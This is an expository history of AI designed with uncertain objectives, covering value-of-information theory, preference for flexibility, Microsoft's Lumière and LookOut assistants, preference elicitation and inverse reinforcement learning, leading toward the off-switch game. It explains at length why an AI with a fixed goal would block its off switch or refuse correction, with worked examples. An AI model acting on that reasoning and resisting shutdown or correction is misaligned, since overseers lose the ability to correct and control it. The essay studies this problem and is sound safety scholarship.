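# How AI came to be designed with uncertain objectives: the ideas before the off-switch game

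## The idea and the argument whose history is traced

The usual way to build an artificial agent is to write down a goal and have the agent pursue it. An agent with an uncertain objective also has a written goal, but it treats that goal as an estimate of something else, in most proposals what the people it works for want, and it assigns probabilities to the different things they might want. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, became interested in such agents largely because of the off switch. A machine that is certain of its goal generally has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, but one that is unsure of its goal and can learn about it from people may have a reason to let them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of the second claim for a simple game between a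 human and a robot.

The authors all worked at the University of California, Berkeley. The ideas in their proof are much older than the proof itself. Decision theorists had one of them by the 1960s, builders of computer assistants used others from the late 1990s, and writers on "Friendly AI" (AI designed to stay benevolent towards people) had their own versions from 2001 on. The historical question is how much the Berkeley group took from these predecessors and how much it rediscovered independently.

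### Utility, expectation and evidence

A traveller can take a bus or a taxi to the station to catch a train. She would most like to catch the train and pay only the bus fare. Catching it by taxi comes second, and missing it comes last. We can give these outcomes the numbers 10, 7 and 0. A rule that gives each outcome a number in this way is called a utility function.

She does not know whether the bus will run on time. If it runs late one morning in five, and a late bus makes her miss her train, then taking the bus gives her 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The average, 8, is the expected utility of taking the bus. The taxi, which we assume never fails, is worth 7, so she takes the bus.

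On another morning she sees a roadworks sign at the corner. She knows from experience that the sign is out on 60% of the mornings when the bus is late and on 10% of the others. In 100 mornings, she expects 20 late buses, 12 of them with the sign out, and 80 buses on time, 8 of them with the sign out. The bus is late on 12 of the 20 mornings with a sign, so seeing the sign raises her probability of a late bus from 20% to 60%. This way of revising a probability on evidence is called Bayes' rule. The bus is now worth only 4 to her, so she takes the taxi.

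The sign changed her probabilities. It did not touch the 10, the 7 or the 0, and nothing she might see on the way to the station could have. In the textbook picture of a rational agent all learning is learning about the world, and the utility function stands outside the process. An objective that the agent treats in this way, as correct by definition, is a fixed objective. It does little harm when the traveller sets her own numbers for her own journey. A machine gets its numbers from somebody else, who may have written down the wrong ones. (To call such a machine certain, or to talk of what it prefers or expects, is shorthand for this kind of arithmetic and implies nothing about feelings.)

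### Two early statements of the problem

Alan Turing spoke of turning off an intelligent machine in his radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual service. It was one of five talks by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, notes that the speakers repeatedly reassured listeners that the machines were not "electronic brains", and that Turing was something of an exception. Turing supposed that a machine might come to think more intelligently than we do. He said we should then feel greatly humbled, even if we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". In that remark he assumed that people would be able to use the switch, and did not ask whether a machine more intelligent than its operators would interfere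 with the power supply.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, was less confident that people could switch a machine off in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought people would eventually understand what such a machine was doing, but perhaps long after it had finished. If a machine acts on its data faster than we can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

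Wiener's examples concern goals that are carried out literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and the company in whose factory his son has just died gives it to him as consolation. A learning machine trained on war games could win on points in a way that destroys the country, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener therefore advised making sure, before starting a machine we cannot interrupt, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

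That sentence already distinguishes the written purpose from the desired one. But the designer is the one in doubt, and has to resolve that doubt before starting the machine, which then runs on whatever purpose it has. Wiener wanted designers to make the two purposes match, while the later idea was to represent the difference between them inside the machine.

### Why a fixed objective resists correction

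In both of these remarks, any difficulty with the switch lies with the people. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described a difficulty that comes from the machine. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Two of these drives are to protect the system itself and to protect its utility function. A version of his argument had appeared in the Friendly AI literature in 2001.

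In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the reason for expecting advanced systems to have utility functions. Someone who prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off by his own standards. By a theorem of economics, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such weaknesses, so Omohundro argued that it will drift towards behaving this way.

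Suppose a robot's utility function counts the games of chess it wins. It will win 1,000 more games if left alone and none if the roboticist unplugs it, and there is a 10% chance that he will. Its expected score is 900 if it does nothing and 1,000 if it can block the plug without giving up any games, so it blocks the plug. It does this even if it places no value on its own existence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention critics who hold that a machine will not resist being switched off unless someone programs it for self-preservation. They reply with a remark by Stuart Russell, a co-author, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

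The same reasoning covers correction, which matters more for this history. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined someone trying to change the chess robot's utility function so that it also played checkers. The changed robot might win 500 games of chess and 500 of checkers, which would be a good result by its new function. But the robot would decide whether to permit the change using its current function, which counts only chess, so it would see the change as a loss of 500 games. An agent with a fixed objective would see any correction worth making this way, because a correction is a change that scores as a loss under the old objective.

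In exceptional cases, an agent might change its own goal. It might adopt a taste for retaliation and show it to others as a deterrent, delete a part of its utility function that will never be worth the resources needed to store it, or accept a modified goal when the alternative is destruction. In each case, the agent still uses its current goal to judge whether the change is worthwhile. None of these cases gives an operator a dependable way to correct a mistake in the goal.

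Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated both tendencies as instrumental reasons, meaning reasons to want something as a means to something else. But he added that the reason to resist change applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will keep revising its subgoals as it learns more, because they are only means and may be mistaken. Bostrom also observed, in passing, that people often let even their final goals drift, perhaps because "we do not know precisely what they are". His remark was about people, but an agent built with the same uncertainty about its written goal would have no reason to defend the wording.

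The argument is very short. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to his friends, but he also recalls audience members standing up red in the face to dispute it. One of the more careful objections, made in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), is that the argument does not apply to a chess program, whose goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. Being unplugged is outside that space, so the program could not start avoiding it however much computing power it had.

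Ordinary chess programs do not seem to resist being shut down, and Omohundro's choice of a chess example makes it easy to confuse them with the systems his argument is about. The argument requires a system that can model the future effects of its actions, including its own shutdown, and can take actions that affect whether it is shut down. The arithmetic implies that such a system will resist shutdown, but it does not imply this for a program that only searches chess positions.

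### The argument in four steps

What would it take for a capable agent, one that does understand what the switch is for, to leave it in working order? The answer whose history is at issue can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective is external. What the agent ought to maximise is a fact outside it, such as what its makers want, and the description it currently has is only an estimate of that fact.
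2. The agent holds a belief over objectives: a probability distribution over the utility functions that might be the right one.
3. What humans say and do is evidence about which of them is right. This includes their reaching for the off switch.
4. So the agent expects to do better, by the objective it is trying to serve, if it stays open to correction.

The traveller's case illustrates the conclusion. Her robot books her transport and is considering a taxi. If she is in a hurry, the taxi is worth 7 to her compared with doing nothing. If she is saving money and would as soon take a later train, it is worth −5. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her being in a hurry. Booking at once therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.2, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The robot can also show her the booking and let her cancel it. She will cancel only if she is not in a hurry,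 so this option has an expected value of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2.

Leaving a decision to a human in this way is called deference. The robot's incentive to defer is 2.0, the difference between 4.2 and the value of the better of its other two options. If waiting for her answer reduced the value of deferring by more than 2.0, because the last taxi was about to leave, the robot would book without asking.

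Step 4 depends on all of the first three. If the objective is not external, and the robot scores a point for every booking, then it learns something about her when she cancels, but this doesn't affect how it scores. A cancel button can therefore only reduce its points. If the objective is external but the robot is certain that the taxi is worth 7 to her, then letting her decide yields 7 at best, and an average of 6.3 if she cancels by mistake one time in ten. The robot gains nothing by asking and has a reason to avoid it.

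The third premise is the easiest to overlook, but it is needed because doubt alone does not make a machine cautious. Suppose the robot is as uncertain as before, but the traveller cancels on the toss of a coin, whatever she wants. Deferring is then worth half of 2.2, so the robot books at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a general result for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices with uncertain effects. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the known truth. Uncertainty about the objective therefore changes what the agent does only when it can observe something that would reduce that uncertainty. The third premise also assumes that what people do is reasonably well connected with what they want.

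An author may take some of these steps without the others. Wiener drew the distinction that the first step depends on, but only as a warning to designers. Bostrom's aside about people comes close to the second. A program that guesses its user's wishes from her behaviour might satisfy the first three steps even if nobody has asked whether it would let her switch it off.

The Berkeley group combined all four in the off-switch game. They proved that if a robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad for a human, and the human judges this correctly, the robot expects to do strictly better by leaving her able to switch it off.

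## The value of information and of keeping options open (1960s and 1970s)

The robot in the taxi example expected to gain by showing the traveller its booking and letting her cancel it. Decision theorists knew the principle behind this gain long before anyone applied it to off switches. If an agent can get information without giving anything up, and can choose whether to use it, the agent can expect to do at least as well with the information as without it.

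Suppose a firm is deciding whether to launch a product. The launch is worth +10 if it goes well, which has probability 0.8, and −20 if it goes badly, which has probability 0.2. Not launching is worth 0. Launching at once therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Now suppose the firm can first ask an informant who knows for certain how the launch would go. The firm then launches only if the news is good, so asking first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the information is worth 8 − 4 = 4.

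To prove that this difference can never be negative, we split the expected utility of each action into one part for each answer the informant might give. Each part is the probability of that answer multiplied by the action's expected utility given that answer.

| | Answer "good" (0.8) | Answer "bad" (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 8 | 0 | 8 |

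A firm that chooses now has to pick one row, and the best it can get is the larger row total, 4. A firm that asks first can pick a different row in each column. The best entry in a column is at least as large as the entry in the row the uninformed firm would have picked, so the best entries together add up to at least the best row total. If f(j, k) is the entry for action j and answer k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

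In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only when one action is best whatever the answer. In the example, good news is worth nothing to the firm because it would have launched anyway. Bad news saves it a loss of 20 and comes one time in five, so the average saving is again 4.

### Who proved it, and why

The usual reference for the theorem is a three-page note of 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle that prompted it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win takes into account only that the champion jockey is riding him, and another takes into account everything the bettor knows about the race. If a probability is simply a logical relation between a statement and some evidence,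 as some philosophers held, both numbers are correct. Ayer asked why she should base her bet on the second. Good answered that she can expect to do better by using it. He treated the evidence she already has as a kind of record, so that looking something up in it is one more observation, and one that takes almost no effort.

Good claimed little originality, acknowledging a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley. L. J. Savage had proved a version of the result in 1954. Torsell also cites Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who in 1931 compared a gambler's expected gains over a series of bets with more knowledge and with less. Frank Ramsey had a proof even earlier, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that went unpublished for decades.

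Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, looked at how the value of the best available action varies with the probability p of some proposition. For the firm, let p be the probability that the launch will go well. Launching is worth 30p − 20 and not launching is worth 0, so the best action is worth 0 while p is below two thirds and 30p − 20 above that. The graph of this value is flat up to two thirds and then slopes upwards. Evidence can move p up or down, but the probabilities it might move to must average out to the present p. Because the graph bends upwards, the average value of the best action at those probabilities cannot be lower than its value at the present p.

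Ramsey's argument also covers evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose a market survey has a 0.8 chance of raising the firm's p from 0.8 to 0.9, and would otherwise lower it to 0.4. The firm would launch after the first result, for an expected 7, and drop the product after the second. The survey raises the firm's expected payoff from 4 to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so it is worth 1.6. A weaker survey, which would move p to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability, is worth nothing, because the firm would launch either way. In Ramsey's own setting the agent can adjust its actions by small degrees, so any relevant evidence changes what it does at least slightly and has a positive value.

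### Paying for information

An agent can compare the value of information with its price if both are in the same units. If asking the perfect informant costs 3, the firm gets 8 − 3 = 5 by asking, which is better than the 4 it gets by launching at once. If asking costs 5, the firm gets only 3 and should launch at once. The most it should pay depends on how sure it already is. If the probability that the launch will go well is 0.98, launching at once is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 before the informant is paid, so the firm should not ask if the price is above 0.4.

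Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), turned this comparison into a working method. They wanted to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, for example to how many items from a batch a manufacturer should test before deciding what to do with it. Their expected value of sample information is the average improvement in the decision that a sample would bring. The manufacturer should take the sample only if that improvement exceeds its cost.

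Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the idea and illustrated it in "Information Value Theory" (1966). A company is bidding for a contract and knows neither its own costs nor the lowest bid its rivals will make. Its costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of about 0.281. Learning its own costs before bidding would raise the expected profit by only about 0.01, while learning the rival bid would double it. The rival bid's range is twice as wide as that of the costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because it helps the company far more in choosing its own bid. The size of an agent's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how much it will give up to ask.

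### When free information can hurt

The theorem is about expectations, so an agent can still be unlucky and lose by following misleading evidence. It also rests on several conditions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the observation must not alter the situation or the options. He illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

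The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusions from the evidence and then choose well. A prisoner has no reason to want an experiment if he believes his captor will make him draw the wrong conclusions from it. A compulsive loser has no reason to want it either, because he will learn the truth and then pick the worst option.

The proof also depends on the theory of choice. It works in Savage's theory, which separates an agent's acts from states of the world that the agent cannot affect, but it fails in evidential decision theory, in which an agent counts its own choice as evidence about the world. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take a transparent box containing $1,000 as well. An evidential decision theorist will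 refuse a free look inside the opaque box. She knows that after looking she would take both boxes, whatever she saw, and she treats taking both as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

### Uncertainty that nothing can reduce

In the firm's case the doubt is about how the launch will turn out. The same arithmetic applies if the doubt is about the objective. Suppose that an agent has a belief over objectives, and gives probability pᵢ to the utility function uᵢ. The expected value of an action a is then

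Σᵢ pᵢ E[uᵢ | a] = E[ū | a], where ū = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ.

The equation holds because it makes no difference whether we average over outcomes first or over objectives first. But ū is itself an ordinary utility function, and an agent that was certain of ū would rank all the actions in exactly the same way. (The uᵢ have to be on a common scale for this. If we multiply one of them by ten, the average changes.)

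An agent that makes a series of choices repeats this calculation at each step with its current probabilities. If nothing it can observe is evidence about its objective, the probabilities and ū never change, and the agent follows the same plan throughout as an agent certain of ū. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall this general fact about Markov decision processes, and it agrees with the value-of-information theorem. An observation irrelevant to the objective leaves the same action best in every column of the table, so it has no value as evidence about the objective.

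Suppose that +10 and −20 are two views of what the launch is worth, and that the agent will never find out which is right. It behaves like an agent that is certain the launch is worth 4. Both agents launch, both would accept a loss of up to 4 to remove an obstacle that would stop the launch, and both count a one-in-ten chance of a random shutdown before the launch as a loss of 0.4.

Such an agent can look cautious. Suppose it gives equal probability to two objectives, plans A and B are each worth 10 on one objective and −20 on the other, and plan C is worth 3 on both. It will choose C, since A and B each average −5. But an agent with the average of the two objectives would also choose C and would be just as keen to prevent interference, so hedging between objectives does not make an agent open to correction.

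### Not knowing one's future tastes

In the 1960s economists began to study uncertainty about objectives that people can expect to resolve, such as not knowing today what one will want next week. Koopmans (1962) took up the question in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper that appeared in print in 1964, as part of a wider interest in long-term planning. A planner in the standard theory ranks all possible futures from the outset, so he gains nothing by leaving a choice open. In a contribution to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described his paper as an attempt to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". These future preferences might be between different goods at the same date, or between the same goods spread differently over time.

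Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the idea its lasting form. He considered a person who first chooses a set of options, such as a restaurant menu, and later picks one thing from it. Suppose a woman has to book a table today for Saturday, and one restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both. If she knew she would want fish, she would be indifferent between the first and the third. If she strictly prefers the third to either of the others, she is acting as though she does not know what she will want to eat.

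Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that she will want fish, in which case fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. Otherwise fish is worth 1 and steak 9. The fish restaurant has an expected value of 7 + 0.3 = 7.3, and the steak restaurant 2.8 + 2.7 = 5.5. At the restaurant with both, she will order whichever she then prefers, for an expected value of 7 + 2.7 = 9.7, so adding steak to the fish menu is worth 2.4 to her. This gain is again the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the averages, because she learns her own mood before choosing a dish.

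Kreps worked in the opposite direction. He started from nothing but a person's ranking of menus and asked when we can explain it by uncertain tastes. Apart from being complete and consistent, the ranking has to meet two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. And if adding some dishes to a menu brings no improvement, adding them to a longer version of that menu must bring none either. If pasta adds nothing to a menu of fish, it adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak. For a finite number of options, Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there are possible future tastes s and numbers U(x, s) such that the person ranks each menu M by

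V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where the maximum runs over the options x on the menu. In words, she adds up, over everything she might turn out to want, the value of the best thing the menu would then offer her.

The formula contains no separate probabilities, because U already combines them with the strength of each taste. The 7 for fish could be a 0.7 chance of something worth 10 or a 0.5 chance of something worth 14, and we could not tell which from any choice between menus. In Kreps's model, different sets of possible tastes can also explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, allowed menus to contain lotteries and showed that the set of possible future preferences is then essentially unique. They also allowed for people who want fewer options, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant with no dessert.

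Someone may, like the dieter, not welcome what her later self will want. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, warned that long-range planners often overlook how likely it is that later preferences will be incompatible with their initial ones. Kreps's diner, by contrast, counts whatever she will want on Saturday as what matters on Saturday, so she leaves the choice open. If she judged Saturday's dinner entirely by today's tastes, she would have no use for the longer menu and might prefer to remove the dishes she expected to tempt her.

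### One person in every role

The decision-makers in this literature are people and firms pursuing their own objectives. A survey or a sample gives a firm facts about its market, but the firm already knows that it wants a profit. In Kreps's model, the same woman books the table, discovers her mood and eats the dinner. Neither line of work covers an agent that pursues what somebody else wants and learns this from the person's behavior.

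The same mathematics applies when a machine chooses the menu, a human chooses from it, and her preferences alone determine the score. If the machine disables its off switch, the only item on her menu is "go ahead". Keeping the switch working adds "stop", and the longer menu is worth at least as much as the shorter one, provided she chooses well. Writing on Friendly AI applied value-of-information reasoning to a machine's goals in 2001, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their own reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information".

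The firm can do as it likes after hearing from its informant, so free information can never lower its expected payoff. But a machine that defers to a person with her hand on a switch gives up the decision. If she always judges correctly, the machine's expected payoff in our example is 8 whether she informs it or decides for it. If she makes enough mistakes, deferring can be worth less than the 4 it would get by acting at once.

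## Computer assistants uncertain about what their users want (1998 to 2007)

In 1993 Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, which built software to infer from users' behaviour what help they needed with applications such as the Excel spreadsheet. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that gave a probability to each of about 40 problems an Excel user might have. Horvitz and his colleagues wanted such a system to take whatever automated actions would maximise the user's expected utility. The system's objective therefore depended on what the user wanted, which it had to estimate using these probabilities.

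### Watching for signs of trouble

The prototype received a stream of mouse and keyboard actions from a special version of Excel. It looked for patterns such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent command, or pausing suddenly after a burst of activity. It related these patterns to what the user might need using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

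Suppose one user in ten wants help at a given moment. Of those who want it, 60% search several menus and then pause, and 5% of the others do the same. By Bayes' rule, a user who shows this pattern has about a 57% chance of wanting help, up from 10%. If she has set the threshold for offering help at 50%, a small window of suggestions appears. She can raise or lower the threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If she ignores the window, it closes with a brief apology, and the program doesn't offer help again until the most likely help topics change.

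Before building the models, the group tested how well human experts could do the same job. The experts sat in another room, watched a subject's screen and typed advice, which the subject believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could identify people's goals by watching, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice misled subjects, who took it seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more advice of the same kind. This is a problem for the premise that what people do is evidence about what they want, because once an assistant has begun to act, some of what its user does is a reaction to the assistant.

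In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a simplified version of the prototype as the Office Assistant, the animated character in Office '97. It covered many goals in each application, sometimes thousands, but considered only the most recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. It also left out the prototype's automatic offers of help, so users saw its guesses only when they asked.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

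Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used the user's utilities to derive the probability thresholds at which a program should offer help. A fixed threshold leaves unexplained why help should appear at 50% and not at 80%. His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that she would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning from which messages led her to open the calendar.

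Let A be the action of opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, and let G be the user's goal of scheduling one. Four outcomes are possible, each with a utility for the user:

EU(act) = p·u(A, G) + (1 − p)·u(A, ¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p·u(¬A, G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A, ¬G)

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the program should act:

p* = c / (c + b), where c = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) and b = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G).

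Here c is the harm done by an unwanted calendar and b is the benefit of a wanted one. If c is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the program should act when p is above 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A question interrupts her, but less than an unwanted calendar does. It also helps her slightly less than going straight ahead when she does want the calendar. With some illustrative utilities, the three options compare as follows:

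| | She wants to schedule | She does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

The threshold formula works for any two of the rows. Asking instead of doing nothing loses 0.1 if she has no such goal and gains 0.4 if she does, so asking is better once p exceeds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Acting instead of asking loses 0.8 if she has no such goal and gains 0.2 if she does, so acting is better once p exceeds 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. LookOut should therefore ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.6, asking is worth 0.84, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.64.

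The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading on a large screen, so its utility is higher there. If that utility rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the program should act without asking once p exceeds 0.6. If questions irritate the user so much that asking has a utility of only 0.6 when she wants to schedule and 0.5 when she doesn't, the program should not ask at any value of p. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

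The taxi robot could ask without any penalty, so it gained by asking whenever it was unsure. LookOut's questions take up the user's attention, so they are worth asking only between the two thresholds.

### Which question to ask

A program that helps with a medical decision could ask dozens of questions about a patient's preferences, but asking them all would take hours, and people find them hard to answer. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed asking only those that might change the decision. Its example was prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A woman can choose one of two tests or none, and then has to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests add to the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how a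 woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but doctors often assumed the same utilities for everyone and recommended testing to all women over 35.

Chajewska and her colleagues at Stanford treated the patient's utility function as a random quantity. Their program starts from the distribution of utility functions in a database of similar people. It finds the best strategy under its current distribution, which requires only the average of the possible utility functions. If the expected loss from using this strategy instead of the patient's true best one is below a set amount, the program recommends it and stops. Otherwise it asks the patient the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution based on the answer, and repeats the process.

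The program asks the patient whether she would prefer some outcome for certain or a gamble with a chance s of the best outcome and a chance 1 − s of the worst. If the best outcome is worth 1 to her and the worst is worth 0, her answer shows whether the certain outcome is worth more or less than s.

Suppose treatment A always leaves a patient with a mild disability, and treatment B cures her with probability 0.4 and otherwise kills her. If death is worth 0 and full health is worth 1, B is worth 0.4. The program assigns equal probability to every value from 0 to 1 for life with the disability, so A is worth 0.5 on average and the program would recommend it. Suppose it first asks whether she values life with the disability at more than 0.4. With probability 0.6 she does, and A is then worth 0.7 on average. Otherwise the program recommends B, which is worth 0.4. Asking gives an average of 0.6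 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, an improvement of 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would give an improvement of 0.075. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best threshold is always a value at which two strategies tie, as A and B do at 0.4, so the program has only a limited number of questions to compare.

They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women, and tested the method on the rest. The model had 108 outcomes. With a loose stopping rule, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter rule took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to at most 0.015. The worst single loss was 0.28 under the loose rule and 0.087 under the strict one. The program's questions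 were answered from the recorded utility functions, not by the women themselves, and the method treats each answer as correct. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with real patients. According to the paper, a significant percentage of them give inconsistent answers even after training.

### Preferences as a hidden state

The program in the prenatal study values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed how this can go wrong and treated the whole interview as one problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state it is in. It receives evidence about the state and keeps a probability distribution over what the state might be. In Boutilier's version the hidden state is the user's utility function, which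 stays the same throughout. The system can ask a question q, which has a cost c(q) and may get a wrong answer, or make a decision d, which ends the process. If P is its current distribution, the value of its position is

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ) ] }.

Here EU(d, P) is the average value of decision d to the user, Pᵣ is the distribution after the answer r, and γ discounts later gains. The system asks the best question if the position it leads to is worth more on average, after subtracting the penalty for asking, than the best decision available now.

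Boutilier illustrates the difference with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each to her, and values the other four at about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she likes. For each pair, the system can make a decision that gives an even chance of either outcome. It can also make a safe decision worth 0.75.

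If the system asks nothing, it should play safe, which is worth 0.75, because a decision aimed at any one pair is worth only 0.35 on average. If it asks whether she likes outcome 1 and she says yes, she must like either 1 and 2 or 1 and 6. Aiming at one of those pairs is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, still less than playing safe. If she says no, four pairs remain, and aiming at one is worth at most 0.5. No single answer changes the decision, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time asks nothing. A system that looks further ahead can identify the pair with an average of 2⅔ questions. If we subtract Boutilier's 0.02 per question and ignore wrong answers and discounting, its expected value is about 0.90.

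Boutilier called his results preliminary. The system did most of its computation before the interview, so it could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But its approximation of V was loose enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

He also mentioned a variation in which the system learns a customer's utility function to predict what she will buy, and maximises its own profit. The customer might then want to conceal her preferences. The system still has a belief over her utility function, but that alone doesn't make it helpful, because its objective is no longer to serve her.

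### Helping without asking

An assistant can also learn what a user wants by watching what she does, without interrupting her. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) built a POMDP whose hidden state is the goal the user is already working towards. The assistant updates its probabilities for her goals as she acts, and chooses actions that minimize the overall cost of reaching the goal.

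When someone is clicking through folders to find a file, an assistant can jump to the folder it predicts she wants. Suppose a right guess saves her three clicks and a wrong one adds two. If the guess has a 0.7 probability of being right, jumping saves 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 clicks on average. At 0.4, it saves nothing on average. Each further click she makes gives the assistant more evidence of where she is going but leaves fewer clicks to save.

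In their 2007 paper, Fern and colleagues argued that in many domains short-sighted rules, which don't plan for what the assistant will learn later, are good enough. Boutilier's example seems to count against this, but his system learns only by asking, whereas Fern's assistant gets evidence from each step its user takes and so has less need to plan for learning. There is also a practical reason to accept such rules. In a longer version of the work, published in 2014, Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best assistive actions is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. The running time of every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

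Fern and colleagues tested the assistant with people performing tasks in two game-like computer environments, and also applied it to folder navigation on a real desktop. They reported that it substantially reduced the user's effort in all three settings and needed only modest computation. The assistant never had to ask what the user was trying to do, though its task was easier because the possible goals were known in advance.

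### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Fern's assistant starts with a list of possible goals. It is harder to infer what someone wants without such a list. In reinforcement learning, the designer provides a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the environment. A program then learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract by Stuart Russell, raised the inverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. Russell later co-wrote the off-switch paper.

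Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given policy. Let V(s) be the total reward that someone following the policy can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state s, her action a* does at least as well as any alternative a:

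Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sums run over all s′.

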